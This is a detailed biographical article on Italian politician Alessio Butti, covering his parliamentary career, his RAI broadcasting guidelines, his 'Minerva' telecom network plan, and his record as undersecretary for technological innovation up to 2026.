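# Alessio Butti: political career from Como to undersecretary for technological innovation

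## From Como to parliament: the Italian Social Movement, National Alliance and the Senate, 1964–2013

Alessio Butti (born in Como on 15 October 1964) is an Italian politician in Brothers of Italy (Fratelli d'Italia, FdI), the right-wing party of prime minister Giorgia Meloni. Since 2022 he has been the undersecretary responsible for digital policy in her government, a post below minister. He is one of the officials behind Law 132 of 2025, Italy's national law on artificial intelligence.

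Butti's career matters for AI policy because Italy put him, a long-serving party politician, in charge of it. By 2013 he had spent about nineteen years in parliament. He drew the most attention there over television policy, particularly how a public broadcaster should divide its airtime and who should be responsible for what its presenters say. He later ran his party's telecommunications policy.

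### Parliament and the parties

The Italian parliament has two chambers with equal powers, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. A bill becomes law only if both pass the same text, and a government needs the confidence of both. Butti has moved between them more than once at general elections. Each parliamentary term is called a legislature and has a number. The eleventh began in 1992 and the sixteenth ended in 2013. Together, the chambers had 945 elected members for most of Butti's career and have had 600 since 2022.

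Butti has belonged to four parties, each of which grew out of the previous one. The Italian Social Movement (MSI) was a post-fascist party founded in 1946, and none of its politicians held a ministry until 1994. In 1995 its leader, Gianfranco Fini, turned it into National Alliance (AN), which presented itself as a more conventional right-wing party. AN ran on a joint list with Silvio Berlusconi's party in 2008 and merged with it the following year to form the People of Freedom (PdL). In December 2012 Meloni, Ignazio La Russa and Guido Crosetto left the PdL and founded FdI.

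Butti moved into AN and then the PdL with most of his party. Joining FdI was more of a personal decision, since most of the PdL's senators stayed where they were. Openpolis' *Camere aperte 2013* (2013), a study of parliamentary activity with data up to 22 December 2012, already lists him under FdI, so he belonged to Meloni's party from its first weeks, almost ten years before it led a government.

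### Occupation and local politics

The fullest short account of his working life is in Centro Studi Inrete's *Lombardia Focus* (2022), which profiles the members of parliament elected in Lombardy that year. Butti is a "giornalista pubblicista", the Italian category for registered journalists who also do other work. He has also been a consultant and a company administrator in weaving, communications and telecommunications. The Senato della Repubblica's *Senators by profession* lists him only as a consultant. The weaving work fits his Como background, as the town is known for its silk industry. The telecommunications work is more relevant to his later career, but the profile gives no company names or dates, so it is hard to tell whether he gained that experience before or after entering politics.

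Butti's local career is harder to trace. Centro Studi Inrete's profile of him mentions no office in Como's city council, in the province or in the local party, though its profiles of other Lombard members often include such posts. Riccardo De Corato's, for example, covers his seats on Milan's city and provincial councils and his time as the city's deputy mayor. Butti may have held no comparable office, but his profile is only a few lines long and deals almost entirely with national politics, so the omission is weak evidence either way. A party would not usually send a 27-year-old to parliament without some record of local work, but it is unclear what work Butti had done, or how he spent the two years between his first and second terms.

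### Five terms in two chambers

Butti served in five legislatures before 2013, with one gap.

| Legislature | Years | Chamber | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 1992–1994 | Chamber of Deputies | MSI |
| 13th | 1996–2001 | Chamber of Deputies | AN |
| 14th | 2001–2006 | Chamber of Deputies | AN |
| 15th | 2006–2008 | Senate | AN |
| 16th | 2008–2013 | Senate | PdL, then FdI from December 2012 |

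Butti first took his seat on 23 April 1992. The corruption investigations that would destroy Italy's governing parties had begun that February, and prosecutors then needed parliament's permission to proceed against its members. On 1 April 1993, he spoke in a debate on requests for this permission. The official record of the sitting, the Camera dei deputati's *Seduta dell'1 aprile 1993* (1993), identifies him as a member of the MSI group.

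Butti's first term, which began in 1992, ended on 14 April 1994, and he did not return to parliament until 9 May 1996. Centro Studi Inrete's profile lists him in the eleventh and thirteenth legislatures but not the twelfth. He was therefore out of parliament when his party first came to power, with politicians from the MSI becoming ministers in Berlusconi's first government. The profile mentions no government post for him in the later years when AN and the PdL governed.

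In 2001 Butti won constituency 8 in the Lombardia 2 district, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Deputati proclamati, circoscrizioni e collegi uninominali di proclamazione*. Most deputies at that election came from single-member constituencies, in which the candidate with the most votes won, and the rest came from party lists. His win is poor evidence of a strong personal following, because the centre-right coalition took all 32 single-member seats in Lombardia 2 and 133 of the 180 across northern Italy, as the tables in *Risultati delle elezioni per la Camera dei deputati del 13 maggio 2001* (2002) show. Securing the coalition's nomination was arguably harder than winning the seat.

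Butti moved to the Senate on 28 April 2006 and kept his seat at the early election of 2008. Some summaries of his career leave out the 2008 election, but Openpolis includes him among the senators who served for more than three years of the legislature that followed. Both elections used closed lists, so voters chose a party, not individual candidates, and a senator's prospects depended heavily on where the party leadership placed him on the list. By then Butti had spent about a decade in AN's parliamentary ranks, and the party evidently wanted to keep him.

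### What he did there

On 3 October 2001 Butti introduced a bill typical of the constituency work that most deputies do. It proposed a national committee to celebrate the centenary of the architect Giuseppe Terragni, who was born in 1904 and built mostly in Como, Butti's home town. The introduction to *Istituzione del Comitato nazionale per le celebrazioni del centenario della nascita* (Butti, 2001) describes Terragni as one of the fathers of Italian rationalism, the country's modernist movement in architecture, and as a co-author of the four articles of 1927 that served as its manifesto.

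Openpolis, an Italian group that campaigns for open public data, provides a broader measure of his second term in the Senate. It gave every member of parliament a productivity score for April 2008 to December 2012. The first signatory and the rapporteur (the member who steers a text through committee) earned points as a bill or motion moved towards completion. Members also earned points for speaking, voting and having colleagues sign their proposals. Introducing a bill counted for almost nothing by itself, which was sensible because only 90 of the 8,590 bills that came from parliament itself in those years became law.

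Butti scored 225.9, which put him 139th among 311 senators. The average for the PdL, his party for nearly all of the period, was 232.7, and the highest score in the Senate was 1,574.8. He missed only 1.4% of electronic votes, compared with a PdL average of 9%.

Openpolis warned that the index was not an exact measurement, and argued that the gap between the top hundred and the bottom hundred mattered more than small differences in rank. On that reading, Butti's output was middling, though he almost never missed a vote. The score may understate his work, because his most visible work in these years took place in a committee. Openpolis lacked much of the data on committees, which parliament did not publish, and it gave no credit for the work that goes with posts such as committee chair or group leader.

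### The RAI committee and the rules for talk shows

A joint committee of deputies and senators, usually known as the "Vigilanza", supervises RAI, Italy's public broadcaster, and can adopt guidelines for its conduct. Butti was active there by 14 March 2007, when he spoke for AN at a hearing with RAI's president and its director general, Claudio Cappon (Commissione di Vigilanza Rai, *Audizione del presidente e del direttore generale della RAI*, 2007). By 2011 he led the PdL's members on the committee and had drafted guidelines on pluralism, meaning the fair representation of different political views.

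The draft set detailed rules. According to an openly mocking article on the news site Blitz Quotidiano, talk shows would have two presenters, one from the left and one from the right, and political guests would appear together, in numbers proportional to their parties' votes. The article also said that unwelcome news stories could air only once every eight days, and that those involving sex would move to late evening. Its tone calls for some caution about the details, but Butti's exchanges with the committee's chairman, Sergio Zavoli, a senator of the opposition Democratic Party (PD), confirm that the draft was prescriptive. Zavoli questioned whether two of its points were admissible: point 16, which would have made the presenters of the Tuesday and Thursday current affairs programmes alternate from week to week, and point 20, which concerned the freedom of news directors to broadcast editorials.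 Blitz Quotidiano reported Butti's reply that the PdL was ready to amend both, and probably others, but did not accept that they were inadmissible. He wanted the committee to reach a vote.

His case rested on the belief that RAI's journalism favoured the left, and he made the same complaint about its news bulletins. After the municipal elections of May 2011 went to a second round in Milan and Naples, he accused TG3, the news programme of RAI's third channel, of using steered interviews and one-sided pictures to make centre-right candidates look bad. He took the matter to Agcom, Italy's communications authority, and said the case would test its independence. Blitz Quotidiano called equal airtime a well-known hobbyhorse of his.

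An opinion piece on Blitz Quotidiano opposed the weekly rotation, arguing that it was really aimed at journalists such as Michele Santoro, Giovanni Floris and Milena Gabanelli, whose programmes often criticised the government. It said that putting them on air less often would irritate viewers and leave the public less informed about the scandals of the day. The writer also suspected that the rotation might be a provocation to distract attention from a more serious change, the effective repeal of the law on equal airtime.

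Another objection concerned competition, because the draft applied only to RAI, while Berlusconi, then prime minister and leader of Butti's party, controlled the largest private television group. Blitz Quotidiano reported that at a protest outside the committee's offices, the trade unionist Fulvio Fammoni announced a complaint to Agcom on the ground that public and private channels could not operate under such different rules. Even a sincere attempt at balance would have restricted RAI but not its main rival.

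RAI's president, Paolo Garimberti, objected to the level of detail. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he told reporters that if the text passed unchanged, people could read it as a vote of no confidence in the whole company, from the board down to the camera operators, because it even specified how to film reaction shots.

The draft also became part of a political bargain, according to l'Unità (2011), a left-wing daily strongly opposed to the government. For a month the PdL's members had held up separate rules on RAI's coverage of the coming referendums. The newspaper reported that they let those rules through in early May after an "exchange", under which the committee would take up Butti's text between 17 and 19 May. Its description of the delay as part of a government plan to make the referendums fail is partisan. The trade itself is plausible, and would mean the PdL cared enough about the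 guidelines to give something up for them.

The committee did approve parts of the text in a milder form, including an article inviting RAI to experiment with new current affairs formats, such as programmes with two presenters. The draft had specified presenters "of different cultural background", but Butti, as rapporteur, accepted an opposition proposal to delete those words and add a reference to pluralism of information. The PD still abstained. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Fabrizio Morri, the PD's group leader on the committee, said that RAI should not endorse the idea that a presenter belongs to a political camp. Without the deleted words, the article changed very little, since RAI could already use two presenters.

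Two other articles had more substance. Article 17 required RAI to state clearly in presenters' contracts that they were responsible for their programmes, and article 19 barred politicians from presenting programmes for two years after leaving elected office. Blitz Quotidiano wrote that the two-year rule smacked of an "anti-Santoro" measure, because Santoro had returned to RAI after a period in the European Parliament. But he had left the parliament in 2005, so the rule could not have kept him off the air in 2011. The rule is also easier to defend as neutral than the rotation of presenters, since it would apply to former politicians of any party. The committee passed both articles, but it is unclear whether it ever adopted the guidelines as a whole or what became of the weekly rotation.

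Butti was still on the committee when he changed party, and he became FdI's group leader there. Before the general election of February 2013, he asked Zavoli to press RAI for an urgent correction of the parties' airtime. A statement on FdI's website quoted his complaint that RAI was ignoring FdI while giving ample coverage to the party of Antonio Ingroia, a former anti-mafia prosecutor, which had no members in parliament. When Butti represented the largest party in parliament, he had wanted airtime to follow votes. FdI had not yet faced a general election, so he now pointed to its sitting members. His Senate term ended on 14 March 2013.

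## Out of parliament and back as the party's telecommunications spokesman, 2013–2022

Butti gave up a strong local position to join FdI. In December 2012 he was the PdL's coordinator for the province of Como, the party's top post there. On 20 December La Provincia di Como reported in *Comuni in ritardo puniti* (2012) that he was close to joining the new party of Ignazio La Russa, an old friend. The choice was not obvious, since he also had close ties to Maurizio Gasparri, another former AN politician, who had decided not to follow La Russa. Blitz Quotidiano then named Butti among the eleven senators who left the PdL to form La Russa's group in the Senate.

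Butti stood for re-election in February 2013. The candidate lists in Civica (2013), an election bulletin, put him second on the Fratelli d'Italia (FdI) list for the Senate in Lombardy, behind Guido Crosetto. That was a good position on a closed list, but the party was too small to win any Senate seats. It won enough votes to form a group in the Chamber, about 700,000 nationally according to a statement by its founders on its website.

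Public records show little of what Butti did over the next five years. VareseNews' *Escono da Forza Italia e rifanno la destra* (2016) describes him as an "ex-senator" at an event in Varese in February 2016. A group of local right-wing politicians was leaving Forza Italia, Berlusconi's party, to run a joint list with FdI. Butti attended alongside FdI's regional coordinator, Paola Frassinetti, so he was still active in the Lombard party while out of office. Some of his work as a consultant and company administrator may also date from this period.

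### Back in the Chamber

Butti returned to the Chamber of Deputies on 23 March 2018. FdI stayed in opposition for the whole legislature, under two governments led by Giuseppe Conte and one by Mario Draghi.

He was vice-president of the Environment Committee and then president of the Committee on Legislation, according to the Como broadcaster Espansione TV. The Committee on Legislation checks whether bills, especially government decrees, are clear, coherent and consistent with existing law. It has equal numbers of majority and opposition members, who take turns as president, so an opposition deputy could lead it.

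His party role mattered more for his later career. As head of Fratelli d'Italia's media and telecommunications department, Butti spoke for the party on most digital questions. When the Chamber voted in 2021 on a decree creating a national cybersecurity agency, he called the agency overdue but entirely appropriate. In a statement published by the party, he objected that the government had used a decree, which gave parliament less chance to examine the subject than an ordinary bill would have.

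### Two networks and one state shareholder

His main subject in these years was the single network, the proposal to bring Italy's competing fixed telecom networks under one owner. The two main networks belonged to TIM and Open Fiber. TIM, the old state monopoly formerly called Telecom Italia, was vertically integrated, meaning that it owned a national grid, much of it copper, and also sold phone and internet services to the public. Open Fiber, a newer company whose fibre served more than 12 million households, was "wholesale only", meaning that it rented its lines to other operators and had no retail customers.

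The state owned shares in both companies through Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), a Treasury-controlled lender that manages Italians' postal savings. In 2022 CDP owned about 10% of TIM, where the French media group Vivendi was the largest shareholder with 24%, according to a November report for Reuters by Pollina and Fonte. CDP also held 60% of Open Fiber. The infrastructure investor Macquarie had held the other 40% since December 2021, as the financial news site BeBeez reported. The American investment firm KKR paid €1.8 billion in 2020 for 37.5% of FiberCop, the TIM unit that owns the last stretch of line to customers' homes, according to SWFI's *CDP Equity, KKR, Macquarie, Open Fiber and TIM Ink MoU* (2022).

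Butti had objected to this arrangement for years. He wanted a single, public network that was not vertically integrated, and defended the idea in Fratelli d'Italia's *Tlc Butti Grillo manifesta confusione pentastellata su rete unica* as a matter of "digital sovereignty" and basic market rules. The Chamber approved an FdI motion on the subject during the second Conte government or shortly before it. Six months later, in Fratelli d'Italia's *Oligarchia di ministri e tecnici non possono decidere senza passare per Parlamento*, Butti complained that the minister, Stefano Patuanelli, was only then calling the operators together and was leaving parliament out.

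Butti also thought that CDP should not own part of two rivals. Under Draghi, he argued that two state-backed companies were building duplicate networks in "false competition" (Fratelli d'Italia's *Silenzio Draghi, Innovazione, Mise e comunicato MEF lasciano interdetti*). In another statement, he said that CDP should sell its shares in both if the government preferred to leave the matter to the market.

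Fratelli d'Italia (2021) took this complaint to Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner. In a letter, the party asked her to attach conditions to a deal then awaiting approval, probably the change in Open Fiber's ownership completed that December. CDP would have to sell its TIM shares, give up its seat on TIM's board and promise never to pursue a vertically integrated single network. The party also asked whether the two companies would really compete for subsidies in areas with poor coverage or divide them up.

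### The 2022 plan

The Draghi government backed a different solution. On 29 May 2022 TIM, Open Fiber, CDP's investment arm, KKR and Macquarie signed a non-binding memorandum to combine TIM's fixed network with Open Fiber's. According to TIM (2022), TIM would first separate the network from its commercial business. CDP would control the combined company, with KKR and Macquarie as minority investors. The parties set themselves a deadline of 31 October to sign binding agreements, which would need approval from the competition authorities and TIM's shareholders.

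TIM's chief executive, Pietro Labriola, wanted the sale mainly to raise cash. The company had €24.6 billion of net debt and shrinking revenue, according to *Italian election frontrunner wants state lender to take control of TIM* (Fonte and Pollina, 2022).

On paper, the plan offered most of what Butti had asked for: a single network under public control, with no retail business. He still opposed it, more because of the price and TIM's future than because of the idea of a single network.

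As Draghi's government entered its final crisis in July, Butti argued in Fratelli d'Italia's *Tim Open Fiber Butti stop operazione e no regali a privati* that CDP could no longer make even a non-binding offer. He called the deal a gift of public money to private and foreign owners and said it would eliminate nearly 10,000 jobs at TIM.

He gave his fullest account on 25 August, when Raffaele Barberio interviewed him for the trade news site Key4biz (Barberio, in *Butti (FdI): "We want Italy to become a European player in telecommunications again"* (2022)). He said Vivendi valued TIM's network at €31–34 billion, while CDP did not want to go above €21–25 billion. Butti thought even €15 billion would be too much for copper lines that Italy planned to retire by 2026. He also compared TIM without its network to a restaurant without a kitchen, arguing that the company could not survive because the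 network produced its cash flow and its best margins.

These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a high price for the network was less surprising if it was TIM's most valuable part. Butti could reply that the copper was overpriced while the long-term value lay in fibre, but he did not make that distinction in the interview.

Butti's last objection was to Open Fiber, which he had once admired but no longer thought capable of leading the merger. He said that its best managers were leaving and that it had already deviated from a business plan adopted in December 2021.

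### Butti's alternative, "Minerva"

Butti proposed to reverse the roles. CDP would take a majority stake in TIM, and TIM would keep its network and absorb Open Fiber's. TIM would then sell all its fixed and mobile customers and become a wholesale-only operator, which would bring lighter regulation under EU rules. It would also sell TIM Brasil, its mobile business in Brazil, because Butti doubted the company could afford the investment in 5G there. The two sales would pay down the debt.

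| | May 2022 memorandum | Butti's plan |
|---|---|---|
| TIM's grid | Leaves TIM and joins Open Fiber's | Stays in TIM, which absorbs Open Fiber's |
| State control | CDP controls a new network company | CDP controls TIM |
| TIM's customers | Stay with TIM | TIM sells them |
| Main source of cash to cut debt | Sale of the grid | Sale of customers and TIM Brasil |

The press came to call this plan "Minerva". Butti did not use the name in the August interview, but Key4biz republished the interview on 2 November under the label "Progetto Minerva", and Reuters was using the name within days. The plan's main elements had not changed.

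The plan also reversed FdI's position on CDP's stake in TIM. In 2021 the party had asked the EU to make CDP leave TIM, and now it wanted CDP to control the company. Butti told Barberio that the party's position had always been consistent and that only the route had changed. This is fair with regard to the network model, since he had long wanted a public, wholesale-only operator. Either route would also have ended CDP's position as a shareholder in two competitors. But selling shares and taking control of a heavily indebted company carried very different risks for the state.

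### The case against it

That risk was the main objection. FIRSTonline's *Tim the right wing target practice that sends the title*, a hostile commentary from the campaign, called the plan convoluted and argued that CDP, which manages postal savings, should stay away from reckless ventures. The May memorandum had CDP buying only the network, whereas Butti's plan would have it take on the whole company, including its debt, and then depend on finding buyers for the parts it did not want.

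Butti said the sales would reduce the debt, but he didn't estimate how much they would raise. After the election, Labriola called TIM Brasil the company's "crown jewel" and a vital source of its core profit, according to Reuters' *Telecom Italia CEO sticks to turnaround plan as govt weighs alternatives* (2022). Labriola had previously run the Brazilian business and had an interest in defending his own plan, but selling TIM Brasil would still reduce the earnings available to service the remaining debt.

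Butti's argument about jobs was weaker than he suggested. He said that keeping the network in TIM would best protect its workers, but his own plan would also have split the company. He did not explain what would happen to the employees who served the customers TIM would sell.

FIRSTonline blamed FdI's interventions for wild swings in TIM's share price, which it said had enriched speculators and hurt small savers. Butti replied that he expected the shares to soar once investors saw a company focused on its network. He also denied any hostility to foreign capital, saying that Vivendi could stay as a minority shareholder and that KKR and Macquarie were welcome to join. He did not say what CDP would pay for its majority or what protection the other owners would have.

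EU competition law posed a problem for both plans, because each would have merged the country's two main fixed networks. An earlier attempt at a single network had faced the same problem, according to FIRSTonline's *Tim rete unica si accelera ma resta l'incognita Antitrust*. Butti accepted that the EU could legitimately object to a new monopoly, and he answered this objection more fully than the one about debt. A wholesale-only company would have no retail arm to favour over its rivals. TIM would also sell its surplus fibre in "black areas", where more than one fast network already exists, so that a second owner could compete there.

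His plans for mobile were more open to regulatory objections. Butti suggested that Vodafone, WindTre and Iliad could take over TIM's mobile customers, which would cut the number of operators from four to three. He presented this as an opportunity for an industry that had long complained about the Italian market. But Vestager had made Wind and Tre sell assets when they merged, and the Commission had no obvious reason to be more lenient about a deal involving the former monopoly.

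Critics also accused FdI of wanting to renationalise the network and interfere in the market. Butti called the first charge "pure bad faith", since the rival May plan would also put the network in state hands. He pointed out that earlier governments had directed CDP's investments in TIM and Open Fiber. He also argued that an Italian company should use the more than €5.5 billion for fibre and 5G due from the recovery plan (PNRR), Italy's investment programme paid for by the EU's post-pandemic fund. The comparison with the May plan was a good answer on public ownership of the grid, but it did less to justify buying the rest of TIM.

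The plan was not settled party policy either. Butti told Barberio that Meloni would decide whether, how and when to present it. According to FIRSTonline, Meloni said during the campaign that the state should buy the network through CDP and leave services to competition, a position vague enough to fit either plan. Her government eventually backed KKR's purchase of the grid, with a state stake of up to 20% (Light Reading's *Italy to take up to 20% stake in TIM's fixed assets*).

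### The 2022 election

Butti got the delay he wanted. Light Reading's *TIM soldiers on amid political turmoil* reported that Labriola had insisted in August that talks were continuing despite the election. But CDP decided to hold back its bid until after the vote on 25 September, and Butti welcomed the decision in EU Reporter's *Italy election frontrunner welcomes CDP's move to delay bid for TIM's grid* (2022). FdI was leading the polls, so CDP had good reason to wait for a government that might want a different plan.

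His own election was almost certain. FdI placed him first on its Senate list for a constituency covering the provinces of Como, Varese, Lecco, Sondrio and Monza e Brianza, and the list was closed, as in 2013. VareseNews' *I posti sicuri e i nomi "di bandiera"* (2022) described his place as safe a month before the vote.

This time FdI took 28.5% of the vote in Lombardy, about twice the 13.9% won by the League, which had been its larger rival on the right in the previous legislature, according to Centro Studi Inrete. Butti won one of the party's nine Senate seats in the region and returned to the chamber on 13 October 2022, nine and a half years after leaving it.

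## Appointment as undersecretary and the first digital programme, from 2022

In mid-October 2022, with Butti back in the Senate, Espansione TV reported that two national newspapers had him on their lists of expected ministers in Meloni's government. Il Giornale listed him for technological innovation and the digital transition, the post that Vittorio Colao, a former chief executive of Vodafone, had held under Draghi. Quotidiano Nazionale named two candidates for the job, Butti and Alberto Barachini of Forza Italia.

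Meloni formed her government on 21 October without a minister for innovation. Ten days later the Council of Ministers, Italy's cabinet, appointed 39 undersecretaries. *Nomina del Sottosegretari di Stato* (2022), a notice from the builders' association ANCE, lists Butti at the Presidency of the Council, the prime minister's office, with technological innovation as his field. Newspapers had correctly predicted his field but not his rank. Barachini became undersecretary for information and publishing.

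### What the lower rank changed

Undersecretaries, unlike ministers, cannot vote in the Council of Ministers. They exercise powers delegated by a minister or the prime minister, which a new decree can narrow. Colao had been a minister without portfolio, with a seat in cabinet but no ministry of his own, and worked through the Department for Digital Transformation in the Presidency of the Council. Butti took over the same department, and its administration changed little, but he had lower formal standing than Colao among the ministers whose cooperation he needed.

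The government also had to change the law, because the rules for the interministerial committee on the digital transition referred to a delegated minister. *D.l. 11.11.2022 n.173* (2022) replaced this with "delegated authority", a term that also covers an undersecretary. Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, criticised both the disappearance of a ministry for innovation and its timing. Innovation had not had a full ministry before, but it did lose a vote in cabinet.

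Meloni set out Butti's powers in a decree of 25 November, which the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2022) published on 6 December. She delegated to him her functions on technological innovation, the digitalisation of public administration, and the Italian and European digital agendas. They include the national broadband strategy, cloud computing for public bodies, digital identity, the interministerial committee and AgID, the government's digital agency. Butti can propose legislation in these areas, check how administrations spend digital funds and represent Italy in international meetings. Artificial intelligence appears once in the decree, in a list of emerging technologies alongside blockchain, augmented reality and quantum technologies.

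He shares responsibility for much of this field. He needs the agreement of the enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso, on the spread of technology among companies, and Urso's ministry also kept its own powers over telecom networks. He works with the public administration minister, Paolo Zangrillo, on the use of public data, and with the disabilities minister, Alessandra Locatelli, who is also from Como, on access to digital services. His general role in cybersecurity is only to "collaborate" with the competent authorities, though he gives the Presidency's agreement on measures under a 2019 law that protects critical networks. The arrangement was most awkward in telecoms, the subject he knew best, because another minister had a strong claim to it.

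In his first comments on the job, Butti told Espansione TV that he had inherited a "fairly critical" situation, was starting almost from zero and expected serious trouble in meeting EU targets. He also wanted Italian companies to handle the country's sensitive data.

### The hearing of 14 December 2022

Butti presented his programme to two Senate committees on 14 December, a day after a similar session in the Chamber. The verbatim record, the Senato della Repubblica's *Comunicazioni del sottosegretario di Stato alla Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri* (2022), shows that he divided his mandate into six areas: connectivity, the digitalisation of public administration, digital skills, the European digital agenda, digital innovation, and investment in innovative companies.

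He spent the most time on connectivity, for which the recovery plan funded five programmes. Infratel, the state company that manages public broadband projects, supplied most of the progress data.

| Programme | Money | Aim | Position in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italia a 1 Giga | €3.8 billion | Fast connections for 8.5 million premises that the market would not serve | Both operators behind |
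| Italia 5G | About €2 billion | Mobile coverage and fibre links to masts | On schedule, after a large cut in the area |
| Scuola connessa | About €260 million | Fibre for about 10,000 schools | Two months late |
| Sanità connessa | €500 million | Fibre for over 12,000 public health facilities | At the design stage |
| Isole minori | €60 million | Undersea cables to 18 small islands | Broadly on schedule |

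Italia a 1 Giga, the largest programme, was in the most trouble. TIM and Open Fiber had won its subsidies, and each had to connect 1% of its assigned addresses by the end of 2022. Both had told Infratel that they would miss the target. Butti expected TIM to reach 0.63% and Open Fiber 0.61%. In his written text for the hearing, *Audizione del Sottosegretario Alessio Butti sulle linee programmatiche*, he put this at 18,559 addresses for TIM against a target of 29,372, and 24,000 for Open Fiber against 39,349. These figures were provisional because Infratel had found inconsistencies in the companies' data and had asked them for an explanation a week earlier. Butti told the senators that he could not yet say whether the work would finish by the June 2026 deadline.

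His figure of 8.5 million premises was already out of date. Butti himself had called it wrong about a month earlier, in a speech to the telecoms association Asstel reported by Business24. In October, Italy had told the European Commission that a detailed survey found only about 6.87 million premises in need of public money. The operators' targets fit the lower number. For the two companies, 1% of addresses came to 29,372 and 39,349, which implies that they had about 6.87 million to connect between them.

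Butti gave two different accounts of the cut in planned 5G coverage. The recovery plan had promised to cover 15,000 square kilometres, about 5% of Italy. Butti told the senators that his predecessors had made a political choice to concentrate on about 440 square kilometres, in parts of densely populated areas and along European transport corridors. When the first tender failed, they did not require bidders to cover even that much in the second. At Asstel, however, he had described the 440 square kilometres as the outgoing government's estimate of the area that private operators would still leave without 5G in 2026. If that estimate was sound, the state had less to pay for and the cut was reasonable. He proposed using about €900 million of leftover money to extend 5G to new areas, including industrial districts, farmland, mountains and nature parks. He also wanted 5G for public services such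 as disaster monitoring, but gave no figure for that.

### How fair was the criticism of Colao?

At Asstel, Butti attacked Colao by name over the fibre target and called the 5G situation left by the previous government "embarrassing, to say the least". The outgoing government described its record very differently in *Italia digitale 2026*, a summary of the strategy it wrote into the recovery plan and began to carry out between February 2021 and October 2022. The summary covers the period before Butti took office, so it does not address his specific charges. TIM and Open Fiber's admission to Infratel that they would miss the target supports his complaint about delays, but it implicates the companies at least as much as Colao.

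Some of the figures Butti gave at the hearing also reflect well on his predecessor. More than 90% of municipalities had joined at least one of the recovery plan's digital programmes, and over 5,000 had obtained money to move their systems to the cloud. Almost 32 million people had downloaded IO, the government's app for public services, and about 41 million used PagoPA, its payment platform. Butti had been in office for six weeks, so he could hardly take credit for these results, which are difficult to reconcile with a start from almost zero.

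Butti was still unimpressed by the municipalities' progress. He argued that digitalisation is either on or off, and that a partly digital service brings few of the benefits. He had limited faith in persuasion and wanted to be able to oblige local authorities to finish the work. Several senators with experience of local government, including some from the governing parties, replied that small towns lacked the staff. Costanzo Della Porta, a mayor from Butti's own party, said that his town had received about €250,000, which he found excessive, while many other towns had nobody competent to manage such sums. Compulsion would not solve the lack of staff, though Butti also promised more support through ANCI, the municipalities' association.

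### The Cloud Act and what the hearing left out

Butti's sharpest warning was about government data. Italy was about to open the National Strategic Hub, a cloud service for public bodies' most sensitive data, with data centres at four sites in Lazio and Lombardy. He told the senators that the US Cloud Act of 2018 still threatened Italy's "digital sovereignty" because the American authorities could ask American companies for access to confidential data at any time. He said France, Germany and Spain had taken precautions that the previous Italian government had apparently either not considered or avoided.

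The concern is reasonable, since the law applies to data that a company under American jurisdiction controls, wherever the servers are, so keeping data in Lombardy does not by itself protect it. But American authorities need a warrant or another legal order, so Butti made their access sound easier than it is. He promised to look for a countermeasure but did not announce one.

The speech also covered health records and digital skills. The recovery plan included €810 million for electronic health records, and Butti wanted a hospital in Cosenza to be able to read the file of a patient from Milan. He wanted at least 70% of the population to have digital skills by 2026 and planned 3,000 local help points to reach two million people.

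Butti did not mention artificial intelligence in the speech or in his written text, and none of the ten senators who spoke asked about it, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier. He came closest with a plan to revive Sperimentazione Italia, a scheme that lets companies and universities test new technologies under a temporary exemption from existing rules. Mariastella Gelmini, a minister under Draghi, asked about semiconductors and the timetable for a single telecom network. The session ended after about an hour, and Butti left his answers for a later meeting or a written reply.

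### The sale of TIM's network

In the written text for the hearing, Butti listed "public control" of the national network among the government's aims. TIM sold its fixed network to a group led by KKR in July 2024, under a plan that limited the state to a minority stake. The government still has special powers to set conditions on strategic companies, but these give it less control than the majority stake he had wanted the state lender CDP to hold.

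The sale also reversed his "Minerva" plan, in which TIM would have kept the grid and sold its customers. The grid now belongs to a company that sells only to other operators, as Butti had long asked, but it was not merged with Open Fiber into a single network. In March 2026 he was still describing that merger as a goal. The outcome was modest for someone who had been his party's main voice on the subject, and it suggests that more senior members of the government made the important decisions on TIM.

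### Broadband and the 2026 deadline

The Comitato Interministeriale per la Transizione Digitale approved a new broadband plan, *Strategia italiana per la Banda Ultra Larga 2023-2026* (2023), on 6 July 2023. Butti had already announced, according to Business24, that Italy had met all the recovery plan's digital targets for the second half of the year, probably 2022, including those for the National Strategic Hub. This is consistent with the poor fibre figures, because Italy could meet its targets for the cloud and public administration while TIM and Open Fiber fell behind on connecting homes.

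Fibre was still a problem in 2026. On 2 March, about four months before the deadline, Butti announced that he had recovered €733 million for disadvantaged areas and for addresses that the existing programmes had left out. Prima Pagina News' *Tlc, Butti* (2026) reported that the money followed complex talks with the European authorities. He again blamed inherited "disasters" and the operators' shortcomings, though blaming what he had inherited had become less convincing after more than three years in office. He was also indirectly admitting that Italia a 1 Giga and the other programmes would not reach everyone by June, whereas in 2022 he had told the senators that together they should reach every Italian family. The €733 million measures available funding, not how many homes the operators had connected.

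In late June Butti said that the European Commission had recently recognised Italy's "enormous" progress (OglioPoNews, *Innovazione, Butti*, 2026). He made a similar claim about the country's digital model in an interview with Il Riformista, which also discussed the Commission's Digital Decade report on member states' progress towards their 2030 targets (Caruso, *Butti e l'Italia che progredisce nel segno dell'IA*, 2026). This is Butti's own summary of the Commission's view, and even if it is accurate, praise for Italy's digital policy overall would be weak evidence about the fibre programme.

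Butti was still in office on 11 November 2026, when il Giornale's *Alessio Butti* (2026) reported his plans for a national data-centre strategy. The strategy would divide data centres into three classes and involve local communities.

### SPID and the electronic identity card

The dispute over digital identity affects far more people directly. Italians log in to public services mainly with SPID, which private companies provide, or with the electronic identity card (CIE), which the state issues. At the 2022 hearing, Butti reported that 33.2 million people had SPID and 32.4 million had the card, though having the card does not mean using it to log in. Cardholders who want to log in with it need their PIN and PUK codes, the CieID app, and either a phone that can read the card's chip or a computer with a card reader (Ripoli, 2026, *CIE al posto dello SPID, come usare la carta d'identità elettronica*).

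The government has wanted to move people from SPID to the electronic identity card (CIE) since late 2022, according to Punto Informatico's *SPID sarà spento, il passaggio alla CIE ha una data indicativa*. At the hearing that December, Lorenzo Basso, a senator from the Democratic Party, praised Butti for promising continuity in services such as SPID. Digital identity is among Butti's delegated powers, so the change falls within his responsibility.

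The SPID companies gained permission to charge an annual fee through a difficult renewal of their agreements with the state in 2025. On 1 January 2026, the postal company Poste Italiane began charging users in their second year or later, as Giornale di Brescia's *Carta d'identità elettronica e Spid, guida all'identità digitale* reported. This gave people a financial reason to switch to the electronic identity card, which has no subscription.

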